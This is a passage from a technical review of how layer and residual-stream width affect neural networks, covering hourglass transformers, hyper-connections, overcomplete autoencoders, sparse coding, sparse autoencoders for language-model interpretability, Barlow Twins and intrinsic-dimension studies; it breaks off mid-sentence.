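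The denoising result is therefore mainly evidence that adding blocks was a better use of weights than making hidden layers very wide. At the small end of the search, five hourglass blocks with only 8 hidden units each scored 21.51 decibels, while a single standard block with 3,075 hidden units scored 21.41. In the sharpening comparison, both networks had four blocks. But the standard network's stream was also wide, with 3,072 numbers for an input of 768, so the main difference was again the size of the hidden layers.

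The map into the wide stream, W_in, hardly needed training. When Chen and colleagues left it at its random starting values in a five-block denoising network, the number of trained parameters fell from 31.4 to 20.5 million and quality barely changed. A random map from 3,072 numbers to 3,546 loses no information, so the first block's trained weights can still extract any weighted sum of the original pixels.

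### Hourglass language models

In a transformer, a wider stream also increases the computation needed for attention. In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by mapping the stream to a narrower vector before attention and back afterwards. Their Hourglass Transformer also replaces each feed-forward block with several hourglass blocks in a row.

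Their most controlled experiment used models with 113 million parameters, 12 layers and a stream width of 768. The standard model had 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward block, and the others divided almost exactly the same number among 5, 6, 8 or 10 successive blocks. Dividing them lowered perplexity from 43.2 to between 42.2 and 42.6. All the models had the same parameter count, attention blocks and stream width, so the gain came from using the hidden units in sequence instead of all at once. Finer division seems to stop helping at some point, since in another set of small models, four blocks of 836 units and eight blocks of 418 both reached a perplexity of 32.8.

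A test of models with 403 million parameters did vary the width of the stream. A standard-shaped model with a stream width of 1,408 and an expansion ratio of 1.5 had a lower loss than one with a width of 1,024 and a ratio of 4, and an hourglass model with a width of 1,952 had the lowest loss. However, the readout was frozen, which may have exaggerated the benefit of a wider stream, because a narrow stream limits how much of the error signal can pass back through the readout.

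For larger models, Liao and colleagues used four hourglass blocks per layer, a wider stream and fewer layers:

| Parameters | Layers, standard | Layers, hourglass | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, hourglass | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 906 million | 24 | 12 | 26.00 | 26.06 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| 3 billion | 28 | 18 | 16.80 | 16.93 | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| 8 billion | 32 | 22 | 13.37 | 13.31 | 70.1% | 70.6% |

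They estimate from curves fitted to these accuracies that the hourglass shape needs 8.7% less training compute to reach the same accuracy. The estimate is based on three sizes, one training run per model and accuracy differences of half a point or less. The hourglass models had slightly worse perplexity at two of the three sizes.

The gain in decoding speed is much larger. With 64,000 tokens of context, the hourglass models generated text 1.93, 1.52 and 1.43 times as fast, from the smallest size to the largest. Halving the number of attention layers halves the stored keys and values that the model has to reread for each new token, so any model with fewer attention layers would get a similar speed-up. The hourglass blocks help preserve quality with fewer layers. A standard-shaped model with 906 million parameters and only 12 layers had a perplexity of 26.85, compared with 26.06 for the hourglass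 model.

That comparison still doesn't isolate width. The hourglass model used about 8% more compute than the 12-layer standard model, and it had 48 feed-forward blocks instead of 12. The parameter counts also leave out the embedding tables. At 906 million parameters, the hourglass model's stream is 960 numbers wider than the 24-layer standard model's. With a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, that adds about 96 million parameters to each table. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their large experiments test the whole design rather than its separate parts.

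The Hourglass Transformer paper also cites two earlier studies in which transformers with narrow hidden layers did worse: the scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues and one from 2024. The most likely reason for the different result is how the weights were divided. In a standard layer with one plain feed-forward block, an expansion ratio of 0.8 leaves attention with 71% of the weights. The 906-million-parameter hourglass model has the same ratio in each block, but attention gets only 20% of the weights because each layer has four blocks and attention works on a narrower vector. The four blocks have 8,064 hidden units in total, 3.2 times the width of the stream, so the model keeps most of the usual hidden width but spreads it over successive steps.

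### Widening only the stream

Other designs widen the stream and leave the blocks almost unchanged. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single residual stream with several parallel ones. In the notation of *xHC* (2026), slightly simplified, each step is

X ← H_res X + H_post F(H_pre X)

where X is a table with one stream per row and F is an ordinary attention or feed-forward block. H_pre blends the streams into one vector for the block to read. H_post sets how much of the block's output goes to each stream, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. *GHC* (2026) gives the usual number of streams as four or fewer and describes the added parameters as negligible. The added computation is small too, because, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains, the expensive blocks still work on vectors of the original width.

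All the streams start as identical copies of the token's vector, so they add no new directions at first. They diverge when blocks add their outputs to them in different proportions. If two blocks output u and v, an ordinary residual stream adds both to the same vector, and a later block receives them only as the sum u + v. With two streams, the network can add u to one and v to the other, and a later block can read either stream or any mixture of the two.

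On this account, the wide stream is a memory of earlier layers, and *Depth Memory* (2026) proposes the same interpretation. The extra dimensions then help by storing intermediate results separately, a different benefit from the separability in Cover's theorem.

Repeated mixing can make training unstable. If each mixing step enlarged the streams by 10%, they would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 blocks. Manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) prevent this by requiring that H_res have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns sum to 1. Mixing can then redistribute what the streams contain but cannot enlarge it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes the constraint as a guard against uncontrolled amplification.

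However, mixing under this constraint can make the streams more alike. If each of two streams keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% from the other, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth at every step. After 20 steps only about 1% of the original difference remains, so the streams stay distinct only if blocks keep writing different things to them. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the constraint reduces the gain from mixing. It also finds that learned reading and writing weights alone are competitive with mHC, and cites evidence that trained models use their streams unevenly. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the learned connections rather than the width.

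*Virtual Width Networks* (2025) divides the streams into smaller pieces so that the network can store outputs from more layers, each in less detail. A stream 8 times the usual width, cut into 64 pieces, could hold compressed outputs from the last 64 layers. ByteDance researchers tested three widths on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.8 billion parameters per token. After 500 billion training tokens, the loss was lower than the standard model's by 0.020 at twice the usual width, 0.028 at four times and 0.035 at eight times.

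The line they fitted to the results has the loss falling by 0.0069 with each doubling of width, but the first doubling lowered it by nearly three times as much. If the fitted line measures the effect of width, most of the first gain must have another cause, such as the learned connections or the added normalisation.

In a larger model, with 3.3 billion parameters in use per token, the eightfold stream reached the standard model's loss with 2.5 times fewer training tokens. The gap in loss was only about 0.032 after 3 trillion tokens, but large models improve so slowly late in training that a small reduction in loss saves many tokens. The main obstacle to very wide streams is the time it takes to move them between memory and processors, and the researchers consider it more practical on current hardware to widen the stream by a factor of 1.5 to 4.

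### Separating width from normalisation

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, published the most careful test of stream width in November 2026. Their design divides the layers into groups, normally four. Inside a group, ordinary transformer layers work on a stream x of width d. A wider stream h, of width D, connects the groups:

x = Rh

h ← norm(h + WΦ(x))

R reads d numbers from the wide stream, Φ stands for all the layers in the group, and W writes the result back. R and W are full matrices, so they can combine the numbers in any linear way. Using them at every block would take too much computation, but the network uses them only once per group, plus one more matrix at each end.

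The feed-forward blocks still expand their input by a factor of 2, so this design puts expansion both inside the blocks and between the groups. With D = 2d, the blocks' hidden layers are the same width as the wide stream.

To separate width from its side effects, Wang and colleagues trained two reduced versions. One only normalises the ordinary stream after each group. The other has the complete design but with D = d, so that nothing is wider. For a standard model with 138 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, the results were:

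| Version | Parameters | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 138.4 million | 3.194 |
| Normalisation only | 138.4 million | 3.171 |
| D/d = 0.75 | 142.9 million | 3.174 |
| D/d = 1 | 144.3 million | 3.157 |
| D/d = 1.5 | 147.3 million | 3.145 |
| D/d = 2 | 150.2 million | 3.130 |
| D/d = 3 | 156.1 million | 3.124 |
| D/d = 4 | 162.0 million | 3.125 |

The loss falls quickly up to a ratio of 2 and hardly at all after that. When the connecting stream is narrower than the layers, the matrices give no advantage over normalisation alone, even though they add 4.5 million parameters.

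Wang and colleagues conclude that the equal-width version adds little beyond normalisation. This is clearest for their largest model. The improvement in loss from each successive change was:

| Size of the standard model | Adding normalisation | Adding the equal-width stream | Doubling its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 138 million | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 245 million | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
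| 404 million | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 626 million | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

Doubling the width accounts for 28% to 46% of the total gain. It also adds parameters, but too few to explain the result. In the 138-million-parameter model, going from equal to double width takes 2.7% more compute. On the standard model's scaling curve, that much extra compute would lower the loss by about 0.005, but the observed drop was 0.027.

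Based on the fitted curves for all five sizes, the standard design needs 1.30 times as many arithmetic operations as the double-width design to reach a loss of 3.00. The double-width design performs slightly fewer operations per second, so its advantage in training time is smaller, roughly 1.26 to 1.28 times. The 1.30 figure includes the benefit of normalisation, so it overstates the benefit of the wider stream alone.

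Depth affects how much the extra width helps. With d fixed at 512 and 128 layers in eight groups, the double-width design lowered the loss by 0.075, but the equal-width version lowered it by 0.061. Very deep models may therefore benefit more from control over the size of the stream than from extra width.

Two more tests support the idea that the wide stream works as a memory. With only one group, which writes to the wide stream once, the loss was 3.188, barely better than the standard model's 3.194. With twelve groups, the loss was 3.117, although the extra matrices also brought the total to 169 million parameters. When Wang and colleagues left R and W at random values, the loss rose from 3.130 to 3.161, which is slightly worse than the trained equal-width version. A random R discards half of what the wide stream contains each time a group reads from it, and training can't change which half.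 The random input map in the image experiments avoided this problem because it discarded nothing and the trained blocks read from the whole stream.

### What the wider stream costs

Wang and colleagues also trained the competing designs on the same data. One was Attention Residuals, which stores earlier outputs separately and lets later layers select from them by attention. To make the speed comparison fair, they had AI agents optimise the code for each design they measured.

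| Design | Stream width | Loss, 138 million | Loss, 404 million | Extra memory, 404 million | Training speed, 404 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 3.194 | 2.816 | none | 100% |
| Hyper-Connections | 4 | 3.153 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| mHC | 4 | 3.146 | 2.767 | 31.4% | 86.1% |
| Virtual Width Networks | 4 | 3.123 | 2.753 | 38.4% | 80.5% |
| Attention Residuals, four groups | 1 | 3.165 | 2.787 | 8.0% | 94.5% |
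| Hierarchical Residuals | 2 | 3.130 | 2.770 | 3.3% | 93.1% |

Virtual Width Networks had the lowest loss at both sizes, but they needed the most memory and trained the slowest. Both Virtual Width Networks and mHC read and write the whole widened stream at every block. When the stream is four times as wide, they move about 17d numbers per block, compared with 3d in a standard model and about 4d with Hierarchical Residuals.

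At the larger size, Hierarchical Residuals had 8% more parameters than the standard model, compared with 3% more for Virtual Width Networks and 1% more for mHC. Hierarchical Residuals therefore achieves its low memory use partly by replacing wide activations with additional weights.

The differences in loss did not reliably carry over to other tests. At the smaller size, Virtual Width Networks averaged 45.9% on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, below the standard model's 46.9%. With two streams, mHC did worse than unconstrained Hyper-Connections (3.187 compared with 3.165), but with four it did slightly better.

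The longest run used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.3 billion per token. After 500 billion tokens, Hierarchical Residuals had lowered the loss from 2.349 to 2.331 and raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4%. This run had no normalisation-only or equal-width version, so the share of the improvement due to width is unknown at that scale. Wang and colleagues have also not yet varied the width of the stream, the width of the blocks and the number of layers together under a fixed compute budget, which would show how much width belongs in each place.

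## Why does an autoencoder wider than its input not simply copy it?

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder maps the input x to a hidden layer, whose activations form a code, and a decoder maps the code to a reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². If the code is narrower than the input, the network has to represent the data with fewer numbers. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014) cites a classic result that, under certain conditions, such a network finds the same directions as principal component analysis, the directions in which the data vary most.

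An autoencoder whose code is at least as wide as its input can achieve zero error by copying. *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022) describes the simplest way to do this, in which the encoder passes each input number to its own hidden unit with a weight of 1, the decoder passes it back, and all other weights are zero. With ReLU, two units per number are enough, as in the three-point example. The error is then zero for random pixels as well as photographs, so the network has learned nothing about photographs.

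A code with more elements than the signal has dimensions is overcomplete. It can still be useful if training makes copying impossible or expensive.

### Adding noise to the input

A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy version N(x) of the input and is trained to reproduce the clean original x. In the notation of *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), its reconstruction function r minimises ‖r(N(x)) − x‖². Copying the input no longer works, because the output would contain the noise too.

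Suppose the input has two independent numbers with variances 1 and 0.01, and the noise adds a variance of 0.1 to each. Copying the noisy input gives an average squared error of 0.2. The best linear reconstruction multiplies each noisy number by v/(v + 0.1), where v is the variance of the clean number. This keeps 91% of the first number and 9% of the second, and halves the error to 0.1. To do this, the network has to learn which directions the data vary in. If the data lie on a curved surface, the network has to learn that surface to move noisy points back towards it, as *Generative Class-conditional Autoencoders* (2014) explains.

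A denoising autoencoder can't simply copy the clean input, even with extra hidden units, because it receives only a corrupted version. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* reports that codes wider than the input often work best in practice. A related method, the contractive autoencoder, leaves the input clean and penalises the encoder if small changes to the input change the code. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes both methods as ways to make the network insensitive to most small disturbances.

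### Sparse coding

Another way to rule out copying is to charge for every active element. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described an image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which together form a dictionary. Their algorithm minimises

‖I − a₁φ₁ − a₂φ₂ − …‖² + λ[S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …]

where σ sets the scale of the weights and λ the importance of sparsity. The cost S can be |a| or log(1 + a²), among others. Either cost is lower for one large weight than for several small ones with the same sum of squares. For each image, the algorithm finds the best weights a, and from time to time it adjusts the patterns.

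Most of the patterns learned from 16 by 16 pixel patches of nature photographs were small and oriented, like the stimuli that excite certain cells in the visual cortex. Principal component analysis instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. The dictionary had 192 patterns for 256 pixels, so this famous result did not require more patterns than pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then examined the overcomplete case, where the patterns overlap and the code uses only those needed to represent a given input.

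Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, illustrate this case with three directions in a plane. Take φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the input be (3, 4). Every exact representation has weights

(3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t)

for some number t. The sum of squared weights is 25 − 10t + 2t², which is smallest at t = 2.5. For t between 0 and 5, the sum of absolute weights is 7 − 0.4t, which is smallest at t = 5.

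| Representation of (3, 4) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two directions only | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Penalising squared activations favours using all three elements, while penalising their absolute values (an L1 penalty) selects one. In general, an exact representation with the smallest L1 penalty needs no more active elements than the input has dimensions, however large the dictionary is. It can need far fewer if some elements lie close to the data, and adding elements makes this more likely.

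The sparse code is also nonlinear. The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 4) have the codes (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), but the sum of the inputs, (3, 4), has the code (0, 0, 5).

Lewicki and Sejnowski generated points from three or four directions in the plane, and their algorithm recovered the directions each time. They also trained a dictionary of 128 elements on speech segments of 64 samples, which needed 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a standard set of 128 waves. Both dictionaries had an expansion ratio of 2, so the reduction came from learning the elements rather than adding more. Olshausen (2013) varied the dictionary's size in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*. As the ratio approached 10, new kinds of pattern appeared and images had a lower L1 penalty at the same accuracy, but noise removal improved only modestly.

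### Storing more features than there are units

Sparsity also lets a narrow layer hold a wide code. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress features f₁, f₂ and so on into fewer units and then recover them:

x = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

With five features and two units, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

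The pentagon works because ReLU can remove the interference. If one feature has the value 1, the product Wᵀx is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero, and ReLU removes the negative values. This leaves the active feature at 0.69, which slightly longer weight vectors can restore to 1. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, both of their outputs are zero, and the inactive feature between them has a positive output instead. If the features are independent, two or more of the five are active 26% of the time at 80% sparsity, but 8% at 90%.

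More dimensions leave room for more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Zhao says important or often active features tend to get the cleanest directions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from their small networks to real ones.

### Sparse autoencoders for language models

If language models use superposition, a single number in the residual stream won't correspond to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by expanding the stream into a much wider code that is mostly zeros. Unlike classical sparse coding, it computes the code in one step instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used

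f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

where dᵢ is column i of W_dec, the direction that unit i adds to the reconstruction. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, the network could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks every activation. In the plane, reconstructing (3, 4) from φ₃ alone means minimising (5 − a)² + λa, so the best activation is 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps only the k largest activations, as in the expand-and-sparsify code.

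The expansion ratios can be far larger than those in the models themselves. Templeton's team trained codes of about 1, 4 and 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose width is not public. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates ratios of 83, 333 and 2,833, assuming the model is as wide as GPT-3. The widest mixture-of-experts layer described above has a ratio of 165. In the Claude codes, fewer than 300 units were active for an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

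### What a larger dictionary adds

Reconstruction improves slowly as the dictionary grows. For codes of astronomy abstracts with 16 active units, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds an error proportional to n^(−0.12), where n is the number of units. Doubling the dictionary lowers the error by 8%, and halving the error would take over 300 times as many units. Gao and colleagues fitted a similar formula to dictionaries for GPT-4. With 32 active units, the formula gives an error of about 36% of the variance for a million units and 30% for 16 million, and the error levels off at 20% as the dictionary grows further. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-unit dictionary, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

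Good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary has found real features. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle, so that no direction is special. A dictionary of a hundred evenly spaced directions, with one active at a time, still reconstructs every point with a squared error of at most 0.1% of its squared length. Gao and colleagues similarly note that an infinitely wide code with one active unit can reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

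Many of the added units also never become active. In Templeton's three dictionaries, 2%, 35% and 65% of the units were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million units were working. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% inactive without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training inactive units to reconstruct the remaining error.

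Widening the dictionary also changes the working units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units for GPT-2, which are 1 to 128 times as wide as its residual stream. They inserted units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some lowered the reconstruction error by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others raised it because they duplicated units already there. Some of these duplicates were finer versions of one old unit, an effect known as feature splitting. The researchers cite an earlier example in which a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate units for letters, digits and encoded text.

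Others combined several old units. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes that come in three colours and three forms. Six units can describe them all, with two active at a time, but nine units can give each combination its own unit, such as "blue square". If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, the combined direction has length √2, so the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 although the code contains no new information. The third direction in the plane example could likewise be a real feature of the data, or just a way to write a mixture of the other two with a lower penalty.

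To test for such mixtures, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a unit for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary size and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

### Are the features the model's own?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give the strongest recent evidence against relying on these dictionaries. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 units. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of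 the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the type with a strict top-k rule recovered 43%.

When all the features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only three of 3,200. Recovery is possible at an expansion ratio of 32, but it depends heavily on the training rule and the data. Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of whether the features have been recovered.

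They then trained dictionaries on Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with partly random versions. One test measured how much variance each version explained. Another replaced parts of the code for "Paris" with parts of the code for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
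| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of sparse autoencoder. A language model's descriptions of what activated the units were also almost as accurate when the decoder stayed near its random start (0.88) as when it was fully trained (0.90). On a test of whether a single unit could identify a concept, fixed random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance.

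However, the version that came closest to matching full training was not very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees, and its encoder trained freely. The versions with fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The experiment shows that poor dictionaries can score well on common tests, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries contain nothing real. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on the method. They cite studies from 2025 in which the features depended on the random starting weights or did poorly in practical applications.

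Some evidence supports the dictionaries. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured each unit's share of the total activation and applied the effective-rank formula to these shares. In toy models with known features, the resulting count correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. But a dictionary can have the right number of features and still represent their directions incorrectly.

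Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude that responded to the same concept in several languages, and others that responded to images even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Accidents of the training text can't easily explain such features, but the researchers chose their main examples for being easy to interpret. There is therefore better evidence for some individual features than for the claim that any dictionary is a complete list of what a model represents.

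### A wide output used only in training

Barlow Twins, a method from 2021 for learning from unlabelled images, penalises redundancy instead of activity. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, distorted each image in two ways, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trained a network to give both versions similar outputs. The trivial solution here is the opposite of copying: a network that ignores its input gives every image the same output. To exclude it, they computed the correlation Cᵢⱼ between output i for one version and output j for the other, over a batch of images, and minimised

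(1 − C₁₁)² + (1 − C₂₂)² + … + λ × (the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j)

The first part makes each output agree across the two versions, and the second discourages different outputs from carrying the same information. After 300 passes through ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on the learned features reached 71.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 57.3% without the second part and 0.1% without the first.

The network had an encoder with 2,048 outputs, followed by a projector with three layers of 8,192 units. The loss applied to the projector's output, but the readout used only the encoder's output. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) explains that users discard the projector after training. With longer training, accuracy rose to 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same encoder trained on labels.

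Accuracy rose each time Zbontar and colleagues widened the projector's output, which surprised them because the encoder's width stayed the same. The accuracy of BYOL, a competing method without a redundancy penalty, fell from 74.1% to 72.3% when they gave it a projector of the same size and widened its other added layers to match.

Like any ReLU layer, the projector can add linear directions without adding information. For example, x and |x| are uncorrelated if x is distributed symmetrically around zero, even though x determines |x|. *TLDR* (2021) confirms the benefit of a very wide output and suggests that having more outputs to decorrelate indirectly makes the encoder's features less redundant. However, the penalty can't reach its target of zero, because the centred outputs for a batch of 2,048 images span at most 2,047 directions, too few for 8,192 uncorrelated outputs.

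Part of the gain may have come from the loss itself. Each of the D outputs has one agreement term and D − 1 redundancy terms, so the relative weight of redundancy is roughly λ(D − 1). With λ fixed at 0.005, going from 2,048 to 8,192 outputs raises this weight from 10 to 41. The original experiment kept λ fixed, so this weight changed along with the width. Accuracy was not very sensitive to λ in a separate test, which suggests that the change in weight isn't the whole explanation.

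Later work has not always favoured wide outputs. *Barlow constrained optimization for Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that, in a system that answers questions about images, 512 directions held about 99% of the variance of wider outputs, and a width of 512 gave the best accuracy. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) tuned λ together with the width and chose 256 outputs over 1,024 and 4,096. Its λ of 0.1632 gives redundancy a relative weight of 41.6, almost the same as in the original design with 8,192 outputs. The training set-ups differ, but the similar weights suggest that a narrow output can work well if λ rises to compensate.

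## Do trained networks use the extra dimensions?

Training doesn't necessarily use the extra dimensions of a wider layer. In the feed-forward layers that Jha and Reagen measured, activations varied little along most of the directions that extra width added. Studies that follow a network from input to output usually estimate intrinsic dimension instead, and tend to find values in the tens in layers with thousands of units. The estimate typically rises in the early layers and falls later. The true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, so the early rise must reflect something else.

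### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances from a data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data are spread evenly around the point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂. The chance that T₁ is less than a fraction u of T₂ is therefore u^d, which makes the average of ln(T₂/T₁) equal to 1/d. The TwoNN estimate turns this around:

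d = 1 / (average of ln(T₂/T₁) over all points)

An older method, the maximum-likelihood estimator of 2004, uses k neighbours of each point x:

d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

and then combines the results for all points. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that both methods aim at the same quantity.

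Small errors in the ratio can change the estimate a lot when the dimension is high. The median ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.017 in 40, so a change of less than 2% in the distances can double the estimate.

The estimated dimension can also depend on scale. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sheet of paper, which is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules and two-dimensional at the scale of a drawing. Noise in the data acts like the paper's thickness and raises estimates based on the nearest neighbours. A variant called Gride therefore compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, and researchers look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

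### A rise and then a fall

In 2019, Ansuini, Laio, Macke and Zoccolan applied TwoNN to image classifiers such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, using sets of 500 ImageNet photographs from a single category. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers, peaked and then fell towards the output.

Recanatesi and colleagues found the same pattern that year in two networks they trained themselves. One classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel pictures of clothing, and its first layer had 25,088 units, an expansion ratio of 32. The other was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The dimension estimates were on the order of ten in both. Applying ReLU raised the estimate by a factor of 1.16 on average, and most of the decrease came from the weight matrices.

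Convolutional layers with random weights already raised the estimates based on close neighbours, so part of the rise was there before training. Training then raised these estimates slightly in the early layers and lowered them substantially in the last ones.

To see whether width controlled the result, Recanatesi and colleagues doubled the number of units in each intermediate layer of the Fashion-MNIST network and retrained it. Accuracy rose by 2.1%, but the dimension estimates barely changed. They concluded that the task and the training algorithm determine the dimension, and that the number of units has little effect on it.

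Their explanation for the later fall is that training algorithms usually compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the weights. Suppose a readout with weights w has to produce y from hidden activations h, and each weight carries independent noise of variance σ². The average squared error is then

(y − w·h)² + σ²‖h‖²

The network can reduce the second term without affecting the first by shrinking any part of h that the readout ignores. Directions that don't help with the task therefore tend to disappear, although a ReLU network can't always remove them completely because ReLU outputs can't be negative. In a network with seven layers of 200 units, adding more noise to the weights during training made the estimates fall more steeply, as this account predicts.

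### The peak in language models

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of language models. It covers five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia. All have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The researchers took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and represented each passage by the vector of its last token, the only one that can contain information about the whole passage. They then applied Gride to 10,000 passages at a time.

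The estimates were in the tens, about a hundredth of the width. They peaked between roughly layers 6 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the output.

Two comparisons connect the main peak with learning. In published copies of Pythia from successive stages of training, the peak grew and sharpened. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the text, the estimates stayed low in every layer of all five models. Shuffled text has the same words in the same proportions, so the variety of words alone can't produce the peak.

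They also trained small neural networks, called probes, to answer questions about a sentence from its vector in a given layer:

| What the probe had to detect | Accuracy around the peak |
|---|---|
| The length of the sentence | Falls |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | Falls, then partly recovers after the peak |
| Two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Reaches or approaches its maximum |
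| A noun or verb replaced at random | Reaches or approaches its maximum |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | Reaches or approaches its maximum |

Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also reached their full accuracy around the peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first completes its analysis of grammar and meaning there.

Different models also arranged the passages in similar ways at their peaks. The researchers found each passage's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how close the two passages were in another model. At the peaks, they were usually close there too. Neighbours at a model's peak were often far apart in its first layer, so the model had rearranged the passages by something other than their surface form.

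The evidence that the peak matters for prediction is weaker. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak started earlier predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the loss. The correlation between the height of the peak and the loss was −0.46, which could be chance (p = 0.09). The 15 combinations include only five models, so they are not independent.

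Studies disagree about how much the peak grows with the model. Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 and found that the peak rose with size, though less than in proportion to width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* compares a small and a larger model from each of three families and finds much less growth:

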